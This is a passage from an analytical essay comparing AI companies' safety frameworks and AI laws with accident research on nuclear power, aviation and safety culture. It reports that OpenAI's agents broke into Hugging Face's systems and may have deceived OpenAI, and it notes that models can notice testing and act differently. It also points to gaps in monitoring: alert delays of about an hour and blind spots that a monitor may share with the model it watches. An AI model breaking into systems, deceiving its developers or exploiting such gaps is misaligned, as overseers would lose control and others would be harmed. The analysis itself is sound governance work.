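| "Safety culture" or "risk culture" | None | None |
| "Near miss" | None | None |
| "Defense in depth" | None | One |
| Comparison with nuclear power or aviation | None | None |

The only match is the heading "Defense in depth" in OpenAI's list of security controls. The phrase means putting several barriers in the way of a threat, so that one failure doesn't let it through. Nuclear engineers use it too, but OpenAI uses it for measures such as encryption and dividing up its networks. The word "nuclear" appears in the framework only in connection with weapons and radiological threats.

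Two companies are not representative of all six. xAI, for instance, takes some of its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and refers to American risk management standards.

Anthropic acknowledges one influence from safety engineering. In its change log, it describes how it judged models and safeguards from 2024 on as "inspired by safety case methodologies". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The method doesn't depend on Perrow, the Berkeley group or the idea of safety culture. Researchers who grade the frameworks draw on other industries more openly. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses developers on 65 criteria adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

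Anthropic and OpenAI do not draw on accident theory in these two policies. They argue that a company may proceed with development if its safeguards are good enough.

Leaving out the theory may still affect which risks developers look for. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if it meets five criteria. One is an identifiable "causal pathway" from the capability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards then have to address "all plausible known vectors" of that harm. Perrow's normal accidents follow pathways that nobody identified beforehand. A company can't list those accidents in advance, but it can limit the damage from them. Some of OpenAI's suggested safeguards, such as restricting a model's internet access and credentials, would help do this because they work regardless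 of what caused the accident.

Anthropic also organizes its analysis around specific threats, but it adds an assessment of overall risk, which at least lets its staff record concerns that fit none of those threats.

### The practices without the theory

The table lists five practices that writers on accidents favor and quotes the relevant wording from each policy. Neither company credits any of these practices to high-reliability research, and both may have adopted them without having read it.

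| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Channels for staff concerns | Commitment: "anonymous or identified reports" | Commitment: "Any employee can raise concerns" |
| Reporting near misses | No scheme, but a commitment to report "noteworthy changes and deviations" | No scheme |
| Authority to halt | Commitment in two scenarios: "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Commitment at the highest risk level: "halt further development" |
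| Drills | No mention | Lower priority: "Deprioritize safety drills" |
| Outside review | Commitment to a roughly yearly check of procedure; mostly an aim for substance: "work toward a practice" | Conditional: "when available and feasible" |

Anthropic gives much more detail on staff concerns. Employees can choose who receives a report, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The board gets quarterly updates on reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to impose contract terms that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic (2026) adds in its log of updates that staff can now also ask informally whether something might be a violation. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports, and refers employees to a separate policy on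 raising concerns.

Both companies built these channels mainly for reporting breaches of the framework, but many near misses break no rule. For example, a model might almost escape a test environment while everyone follows the approved procedure, and an engineer who noticed would have no noncompliance to report. Vaughan's account of Challenger describes people in roughly that position, who followed rules that had become too lax.

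Anthropic's nearest equivalent to near-miss reporting concerns its own safeguards. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. If its practice later departs from that description, even temporarily, it must discuss noteworthy cases in the next report. This is a good way to catch normalization of deviance, because it records the company's practice at a given date. But each report covers only departures from the previous one, so the cumulative effect of a series of small changes could go unnoticed.

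In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic also publicly reported four ways it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and others were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk.

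In two of the four cases, the developer then relaxed the rule it had failed to meet. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. The shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and nobody could measure the margin with confidence. These are sensible reasons, but people in a drifting organization usually have sensible reasons too, so the list of cases is better evidence that the developer is open about its failures than that it learns from them.

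OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. That could cover a near miss, if somebody recognized it as one. OpenAI also lists an absence of unexpected failures in earlier use among the possible signs that a model has good values, which is the kind of reassurance that high-reliability organizations are supposed to distrust. But it lists adversarial testing as well, and it warns in a footnote that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

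Both companies reserve the power to halt a release for senior leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint board members, must also approve a release if the case for it relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

Anthropic firmly promises to delay only for models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. Even then, the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. In other cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" but does not commit to doing so.

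OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster" and wants its recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The board may reverse a decision.

In these policies, neither company promises ordinary staff anything like a carrier sailor's authority to stop flight operations. This may be because stopping a big training run probably costs far more than pausing flights. But a company could still let any engineer call a short pause and let executives decide whether to extend it.

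Drills are the only practice that either company openly makes a lower priority. OpenAI says it is shifting its attention to the "more durable approach" of continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards. That may well test software better, but it is a poor substitute for practicing an emergency, because it doesn't show whether the person on call at night knows whom to wake or believes she is allowed to shut something down.

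Anthropic's commitment to outside review is stronger for procedure than for substance. About once a year, it will commission a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural promises, but this review won't judge whether the outcomes were safe. Anthropic must have outsiders review the substance of a Risk Report only if the Trust asks, or if the report covers one of the very powerful models described above and its public version omits important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. They receive the report around the time the board does, after the executives have approved it, so their comments may come too late to change the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board completes its own, and might require this later.

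Anthropic also shares the full report with employees, who could object to it too. Until July 2026 it had to go to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now it must go to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Two kinds of safety conflict here, because restricting information protects a model from theft but also reduces the number of people who might spot a mistake.

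OpenAI will have outsiders test a model if it decides the model warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. It is much firmer about computer security, requiring regular outside audits for models above its "High" risk threshold. Google DeepMind promises on its summary page, *Frontier safety*, to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the latest version of the framework better overall but its new governance section thin, with limited accountability to outsiders.

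### Stopping work on Astra

OpenAI had to use its power to halt work in the summer of 2026. On August 7, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

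OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also paused any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It writes that the work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

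OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a developer can stop for a while despite close competition, although two weeks is short and the company had just had a serious breach. Before the breach, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run and test in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring afterwards, so it learned from harm to another company. Near-miss reporting is meant to let organizations learn before such harm occurs.

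It is less clear whether OpenAI did what its framework required. When a model is at the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed work on Astra and paused much of it, but some training continued under the stricter security rules. The company might reply that it had specified the safeguards by then, or that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. It confirmed this on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it still described the update as a future step.

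One of the new measures is closer to flight-deck practice than anything in the framework. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Barkett and colleagues want, and gives the decision to people close to the work. But an expectation is weaker than a formal right to stop, and OpenAI doesn't mention any protection for a team that stops an expensive run over a false alarm.

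OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something, and the teams then have up to 30 minutes to decide what to do. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. That may be fine if the agent is sealed off from other systems, but if it has already got out, an hour is a long time for software. Maas raised this worry about tight coupling in 2018.

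OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Companies that say they value safety rarely give such a concrete figure for the resources they devote to it, though this one is self-reported and covers only one safeguard.

### Borrowing from other industries outside the frameworks

Companies compare AI with other industries more freely outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI made its clearest comparison in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those in "other safety-critical industries". OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a commitment, but the company is working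 on a framework to codify the practices.

OpenAI borrows the safety case from engineering and recommends conditions on training. It expects that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability. OpenAI seems to mean that new models behave in ways that can't be predicted from knowledge of the old ones, which is only a little like Perrow's idea, since he was writing about interactions among the parts of a system. In that passage, OpenAI acknowledges no limits to the evidence for safety cases themselves.

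The phrase "defense in depth" has also spread beyond computer security. OpenAI's August statement used it for controls that isolate its research systems. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was using it as the heading for safeguards across a model's whole life, from research to public release. Anthropic had used the phrase in 2024 for a plan to prevent misuse with four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers immediately, slower checks afterward, and a rapid response when someone gets around the other layers. Anthropic described the plan as non-binding.

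These statements present layers as beneficial without mentioning the dispute over redundancy. AI companies have a particular reason to worry about failures that disable several layers at once, because they increasingly build the layers out of AI. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and sees this as the way for safeguards to keep pace with capabilities. If the monitoring model and the model it monitors were trained similarly, they may share blind spots. A company could reduce that risk by using models with different origins or by keeping some simple barriers that contain no AI.

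OpenAI also says it designed its new network controls so that a single compromise can't give access to the internet or to other internal networks. That is a sensible minimum, but testing the controls against combinations of faults, like the one at Three Mile Island, would be more informative. OpenAI plans to attack its own boundaries continuously with simulated intruders, and these attacks could include such combinations.

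### Two former employees

The best-known use of "safety culture" about an AI company came from Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that the company's safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in a reply that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He also thanked Leike for his contributions to OpenAI's safety culture.

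Leike stated this as a fact about his workplace and used it to argue that OpenAI should put safety first. He borrowed the phrase "safety culture" from safety research but used it in its everyday sense, and he didn't discuss whether culture causes accidents or whether the idea suits AI. His remark is more credible because he was a senior insider and Altman conceded part of it. But he was leaving after disagreements with the company's leaders, and he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

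The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The team carried out the framework and assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says that the team remains.

David Robinson's October 2026 criticism goes further into accident research. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. According to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP story in Japan Today, he argued in The Atlantic that leading AI labs should work like the aviation or nuclear industry, with careful planning and layers of redundant safeguards. He blamed the summer's incidents on the "speed and flexibility" with which people in the labs work.

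Robinson calls human error "inevitable" but thinks good safeguards can keep it from becoming a disaster. That puts him near the high-reliability school and far from Perrow. AFP reports him arguing outright for redundancy, with no mention of the objections to it. He also raises a difficulty that reactor engineers don't face, which is that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them and may behave differently afterward.

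The current version of the framework he helped create contains no comparison with aviation or nuclear power. It also fits his complaint about speed quite well. In 2025, OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often than ever, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, along with periodic deeper checks. A high-reliability organization would ideally delay releases until the tests were done.

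Japan Today includes no reply from OpenAI. The company had made the same comparison shortly before in its statement on safety cases, so the two sides agree on which industries to learn from. They disagree about what a lab may do before it meets that standard. OpenAI continues to train models while working toward the standard, whereas Robinson thinks a place where such incidents can happen is "no place to grow artificial minds" that could be smarter than people.

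## What laws, codes and standards require

Governments could settle the disagreement between Robinson and OpenAI by law, but so far they have mostly asked AI developers for documents and procedures, such as published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Few official texts call for a particular culture, and the vocabulary of the most direct one seems to come from banking.

### The European measure on risk culture

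The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the European market. A company can show that it meets those duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, the eighth of which includes promoting "a healthy risk culture".

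Companies that sign promise to make sure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure gives seven examples of signs that a company is succeeding:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. People can speak clearly about decisions that affect systemic risk, and challenge them.
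3. Staff who assess and reduce risk have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
6. The company reminds workers every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers.
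7. It does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have good reason to believe.

The list ends with "and/or", so a company need not show all seven, and no combination guarantees that it has complied. By contrast, a company is presumed to meet the rule on responsibility for risk if it suitably fills four roles: a board committee that oversees risk, executives in research or products who manage it, an executive outside those businesses who monitors it, and someone such as a head of internal audit who checks that the arrangement works. An inspector can confirm most of this from an organization chart.

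The Code binds only the companies that sign it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that others can show compliance with the Act in other ways. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. The Commission was due to gain powers to demand information, get access to models or order recalls on August 2, 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. But the articles behind the eighth commitment are about assessing and reducing risk and don't mention culture, so it would be hard to fine a company with thorough risk assessments just because its staff were afraid to speak up.

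Other parts of the chapter are closer to the research on high-reliability organizations, though Samwald and colleagues don't present them as such. Companies must report a serious incident to the Commission's AI Office within two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Near misses, a term that Anthropic's and OpenAI's main policies don't use, can oblige a company to reassess its framework or its case that a model is safe. But a company has to send the AI Office data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident, so the office may never learn about the others.

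In the preamble, Samwald and colleagues explain that companies must start keeping records before anything goes wrong because the information that could explain an incident is often scattered across an organization, and staff may have lost or overwritten it by the time anyone looks. This closely resembles Turner's account of failures that incubate unnoticed. They add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, a principle that also underlies aviation's no-fault reporting.

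The Code assumes that culture affects risk and uses that assumption to set conditions on selling models in Europe. Samwald and colleagues concede that finding the most effective ways to make these models safe "remains an evolving challenge", but this caution is about AI safety in general, and they attach none specifically to the measure on culture.

### Where the wording came from

The measure on risk culture cites no source, but its vocabulary is familiar from finance. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published guidance on judging a bank's risk culture. Its four indicators are tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. The first three signs in the European list closely match three of these, and the rule on roles covers the fourth, accountability. The roles resemble the "three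 lines of defense" common in banks, where one group takes the risks, another monitors them and internal auditors check both.

Banks make money by taking risks, so their supervisors worry about *excessive* risk-taking, and the Code uses the same word. The definition of safety culture that nuclear experts wrote in 1991 gives safety overriding priority. A "balanced" approach is a weaker requirement, since someone could weigh a risk carefully, decide the product was worth it, and still satisfy the Code's wording on culture.

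Campos, Papadatos and colleagues published a similar structure in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in February 2025, five months before the final Code. They propose a risk owner for each risk, oversight by the board, and auditors who are insulated from peer pressure and can challenge decisions. These correspond to three of the Code's four roles. The timing allows for some influence, but both groups could easily have taken the structure from corporate governance.

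Campos and colleagues mainly borrow a way of calculating risk from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers draw a tree of the events that could follow a failure and another of the faults that could cause it, then estimate the probabilities. The American reactor study of the 1970s used this method. Campos and colleagues think it can uncover "large parts of the risk landscape", whereas Perrow worried about the risks that nobody thinks to include. They partly address this worry by asking for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed.

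They call the practices of other industries "tried and tested", but acknowledge that nobody had yet studied in detail how the usual steps apply to AI developers. They argue that, as a condition of development, a company should set a maximum level of risk and stay below it.

How much safety this provides depends on the maximum. One of their examples is a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that level, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 65%. They also cite the aviation standard that Navaie used as an analogy, which allows less than one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The 10% is only an illustration, but it shows that a developer could copy aviation's method without coming near its safety record.

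The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in March, included a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report risks to the authorities. The final version mentions non-retaliation only as the last of its seven examples of signs of a healthy culture. Workers may have lost little in practice, since existing European whistleblower law still applies, as Samwald and colleagues point out.

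### What the American nuclear regulator chose

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided against making safety culture a legal requirement after about three years of work with the industry and other interested groups. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) sets out an "expectation" that everyone who performs or oversees regulated work will maintain a positive safety culture. The commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, had said the draft was not an enforceable regulation, according to The Day's *NRC to adopt safety culture policy*. The draft defined safety culture as the values and behavior that result when leaders and individuals together commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

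The Day's *NRC issues safety culture policy* lists the nine traits in the final statement. The European list has a rough counterpart for most of them:

| Nuclear trait | Nearest sign in the European Code |
|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders set the tone |
| Effective safety communication | People can speak clearly about risk decisions |
| Environment for raising concerns | Surveys show that staff are comfortable; no retaliation |
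| Problem identification and resolution | Staff use reporting channels and the company acts |
| Questioning attitude | People can challenge decisions |
| Personal accountability | Not on the list, but covered by the rule on roles |
| Continuous learning | None |
| Work processes | None |
| Respectful work environment | None |

The European list and the nuclear traits match only loosely on questioning. A company can allow people to challenge decisions even if none of its staff want to. A questioning attitude is a habit of doubting one's own assumptions, even when there is no decision to challenge, and is close to the high-reliability principle of reluctance to simplify. The European list also includes incentives, which the nuclear traits don't mention by name. That is an advantage for a rule about AI companies, where staff may own shares whose value depends on the next release.

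In a brochure issued with the statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2011) warns that the traits "were not developed for inspection purposes" and that other traits may matter too. In the opening message, the chairman says that "a number of significant events" have demonstrated the importance of safety culture. The chairman states this as fact and uses accidents as evidence, the same method that makes the Challenger evidence hard to interpret. The commission admits limits to its list of traits, but does not qualify the idea that culture prevents accidents.

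In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Dave Lochbaum (2014), a critic of the nuclear industry, wrote scathingly that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was officially on record that positive safety cultures are "swell" but had done nothing to require them. Plant owners indeed did not have to have a positive safety culture, but federal rules already prohibited nuclear employers from punishing staff who raised safety concerns. The commission therefore enforced some of the conduct that a good culture involves and only encouraged the rest.

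The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also addresses culture indirectly, through reactor inspections, which it changed in 2006 to take fuller account of safety culture, according to its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page. When inspectors find a fault, they ask whether a habit contributed to it, such as skipping steps in a procedure or keeping quiet about a problem. If the same habits keep turning up, the regulator can press the owner to have its safety culture assessed.

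### Why attitudes are hard to inspect

The nuclear regulator's caution makes sense when one tries to use the European signs as a test. If 400 people at a company answer an anonymous survey and 95% say they are comfortable raising concerns, the other 20 could still include the only people who know about a serious fault. At Morton Thiokol, a small group of engineers did raise the warning that mattered. The problem was how managers responded, which a survey about comfort might have missed.

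The number of internal reports is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 40 a year to 10, staff may have found fewer problems or may have given up reporting them. A high number could mean that people trust the system or that a lot is going wrong. An inspector would have to read the reports and talk to the people who wrote them to know which explanation is right.

There is also the effect of being watched. The annual reminder about whistleblower protection is the easiest of the seven signs to prove, and a company could send it by email to people who are afraid to use it. If survey results count toward compliance, managers have a reason to tell staff what a good answer looks like. None of this makes the signs useless, since a company that retaliates against staff plainly has a problem. They are better at exposing a bad culture than at confirming a good one. (Whether scores on culture surveys predict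 accidents at all is a separate question, for the evidence from other industries.)

European regulators could borrow the inspectors' method and work backward from incidents. The Code gives them some of the information they would need, because companies must describe the chain of events behind each serious incident. However, the required root cause analysis is mostly about the model: what it produced, which inputs led to that, and which safeguards failed. Companies don't have to explain in that analysis why nobody acted on an earlier warning, so the AI Office would have to ask them.

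### Rules that mostly leave culture out

The other official texts in this sample also contain plenty on procedure and little on attitudes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general framework for managing AI risk. AI developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the White House accord followed that September.

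| Text | On culture | Staff who raise concerns | Incident reports | Outside review | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | "Safety-first mindset" | Suggests protection | Suggests a process | Suggests it | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Protection and an anonymous channel | Usually within 15 days | Companies describe any use of it | Law |
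| White House accord | Nothing in its four steps | Nothing in its four steps | Nothing in its four steps | An outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |

NIST comes closest to naming safety culture. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and states that the actions under them are not a checklist. One outcome under "govern" is that an organization's policies foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset", as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-4.1*. The accompanying guidance says that a risk culture "can help" organizations identify their most critical risks. It also mentions lines of defense, so finance seems to have influenced the American text as well.

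NIST's framework is voluntary, and its wording, "can help", is suitably modest. It recommends good management to any organization that builds or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer. Because it is so broad, it offers little guidance on the particular hazards of training the most capable models. NIST is now revising the framework.

SB 53, by contrast, requires specific procedures and doesn't mention mindsets. A large developer must publish a safety framework and give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report a danger. The company must then update the person who made the report every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter. The European Code treats "appropriate" action on reports as a sign of a healthy culture. California's monthly update is less demanding, but an official can check whether the company gave it. The state's attorney general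 can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

SB 53 is weaker on near misses. It requires developers to report most kinds of incident only if somebody was hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The European deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits such an event much better. SB 53 may still matter in this case. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that a class-action lawsuit over the break-in cites the law in arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously.

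New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is broadly similar and also requires practices linked to safety culture without naming it. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both states' laws rest on the premise that outsiders need to know what developers are doing. That premise doesn't depend on a theory of accidents, so it would hold whether Perrow or the Berkeley group was right.

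The Seoul commitments did more to spread safety frameworks than to shape the organizations that write them. Three developers already had such policies, and Campos and colleagues count thirteen more that agreed to publish one by the following February. Signatories also promised to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out their plans. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. This is a firm restraint, but each company sets its own thresholds.

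The same series of summits led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, who also helped lead the drafting of the European Code. The report describes research and makes no policy recommendations, so it sets no requirements for company culture. The second edition, from February 2026, presents "defence-in-depth" as a way to compensate for the unreliability of individual safeguards. It also says there is little evidence on how well today's safeguards work in practice. Of the official AI texts discussed here, it comes closest to acknowledging limits in the evidence, but only for AI safeguards, not for the older theories about organizations.

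### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord, one page of which is signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to set up four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor the models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then checks them again (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Finally, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems reported.

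Steinbock was right that the accord includes external auditing, but the auditors report to the company's own board, so Görgen also had a point. This structure resembles the European rule on roles and probably derives from the same lines-of-defense model. The accord includes no protected channel for staff to raise concerns. According to a New York Times report that Duball describes, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company ignored them. An auditor who reviews existing controls would not necessarily have heard from those employees.

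The signers do not use accident theory, but two remarks from the day of the signing are relevant to it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "there's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Under the nuclear regulator's definition of safety culture, such conflicts do arise, and people should put safety first when they do. Trump argued that it is hard for outsiders to examine the models because "they're very complex". Perrow would have agreed that they are complex, but in his theory complexity also keeps operators from fully understanding their own systems, so it is a poor reason to leave them in charge.

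Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line about the accord saying that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". The companies did agree on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a first board review of compliance by the same date.

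The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the companies have to write the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. An auditor could use that time to argue for strict standards. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and it doesn't make companies answer to a regulator if they reject their auditor's advice.

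## What the evidence supports of the borrowed claims

An auditor hired under the White House accord would need to know which features of a company make accidents less likely. Writers on AI governance have borrowed four claims about this from safety research and often state them as fact: accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems; high-reliability organizations avoid catastrophe; safety culture prevents accidents; and people in every industry come to accept departures from safety standards.

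All four claims are hard to test because disasters are too rare for researchers to simply compare many organizations that had one with many that didn't. Instead, researchers study small failures, near misses or single disasters in detail, and then have to argue that their findings also hold for the disasters they care about.

### "Accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems"

Even fifty years of safe operation at a plant can't refute Perrow's theory, because the theory gives no accident rate and, as the earlier calculation showed, any constant risk makes an accident almost certain in the long run. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies this as one obstacle to testing the theory, since no past record rules out a future normal accident.

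Researchers also have no agreed way to measure complexity and coupling. Perrow placed industries on his chart by judgment, which leaves room for hindsight. An investigator can nearly always find an unplanned interaction after an accident, and could decide after a long safe period that the system had more slack than people thought. A fair test requires someone to score the systems before looking at their accidents.

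In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticized the theory's loose definitions and argued that, in its original form, it explains only a very small share of accidents. Perrow largely conceded the second point in his later writing. The concession is fair, but it leaves few confirmed examples of normal accidents.

Frederick Wolf tried to measure the two properties and test the theory statistically. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that there had been "very few tests" of it since 1984. Refineries suit this test because there are many of them and they leak often enough for researchers to count the leaks. A companion paper, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and presented interactive complexity and available resources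 as predictors of reliability. Wolf connected resources with coupling, presumably because spare money and staff give a plant more slack. The relationship between resources and reliability was statistically significant (p = .01), so if there were no relationship, one at least this strong would appear by chance about 1% of the time.

"Validated" is too strong here. Most accidental releases are probably not normal accidents in Perrow's sense. A leak from a corroded pipe, for example, is a component failure. A more complex refinery may also leak more just because it has more pipes. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, either.

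The result on resources could support either normal accident theory or high-reliability theory. A related study, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, covers the same number of refineries over the same five years, so it probably uses the same sample. It controls for complexity and coupling and still finds a relationship between resources and accidental releases. This relationship supports Perrow when Wolf counts resources as part of coupling, but when resources are a separate factor, a high-reliability theorist could argue that well-funded plants are better run.

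In his 1993 study of nuclear weapons, Sagan used archives and case histories to test Perrow's normal accident theory. He chose nuclear weapons as a demanding test because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear war or an accidental nuclear detonation.

One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the signal to take off, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. Someone had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

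This is close to what Perrow described, because two small faults interacted through a system meant to improve security. But a high-reliability theorist could point out that people noticed the mistake and had time to correct it. Sagan's near misses show that the good safety record hid a lot of danger, and his evidence that the organizations learned poorly from them counts against high-reliability theory's optimism. We can't tell from these near misses how often such an event would become a catastrophe, because none of them did.

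Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, but reject Perrow's conclusion as too pessimistic. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, even though many of the cheapest remedies make a system simpler. Designers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or use connectors that fit together only one way. They can also limit the harm from accidents that nobody foresaw, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

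The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since Perrow also recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs. Dulac and colleagues admit that people build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and work more efficiently. A defender of Perrow can therefore argue that builders who keep the complexity and coupling for performance should expect some accidents that nobody foresaw. That claim is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that accidents are inevitable.

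### "High-reliability organizations avoid catastrophe"

The Berkeley researchers chose organizations that had already done well. But suppose 100 organizations run the same dangerous technology equally well, and each has a 2% chance of a catastrophe every year. After 20 years, about 67 would still have a clean record. A researcher who visited a few of those would meet careful people with strong habits and might credit the habits for the record. To find out whether the habits made a difference, she would also need to visit some of the other 33.

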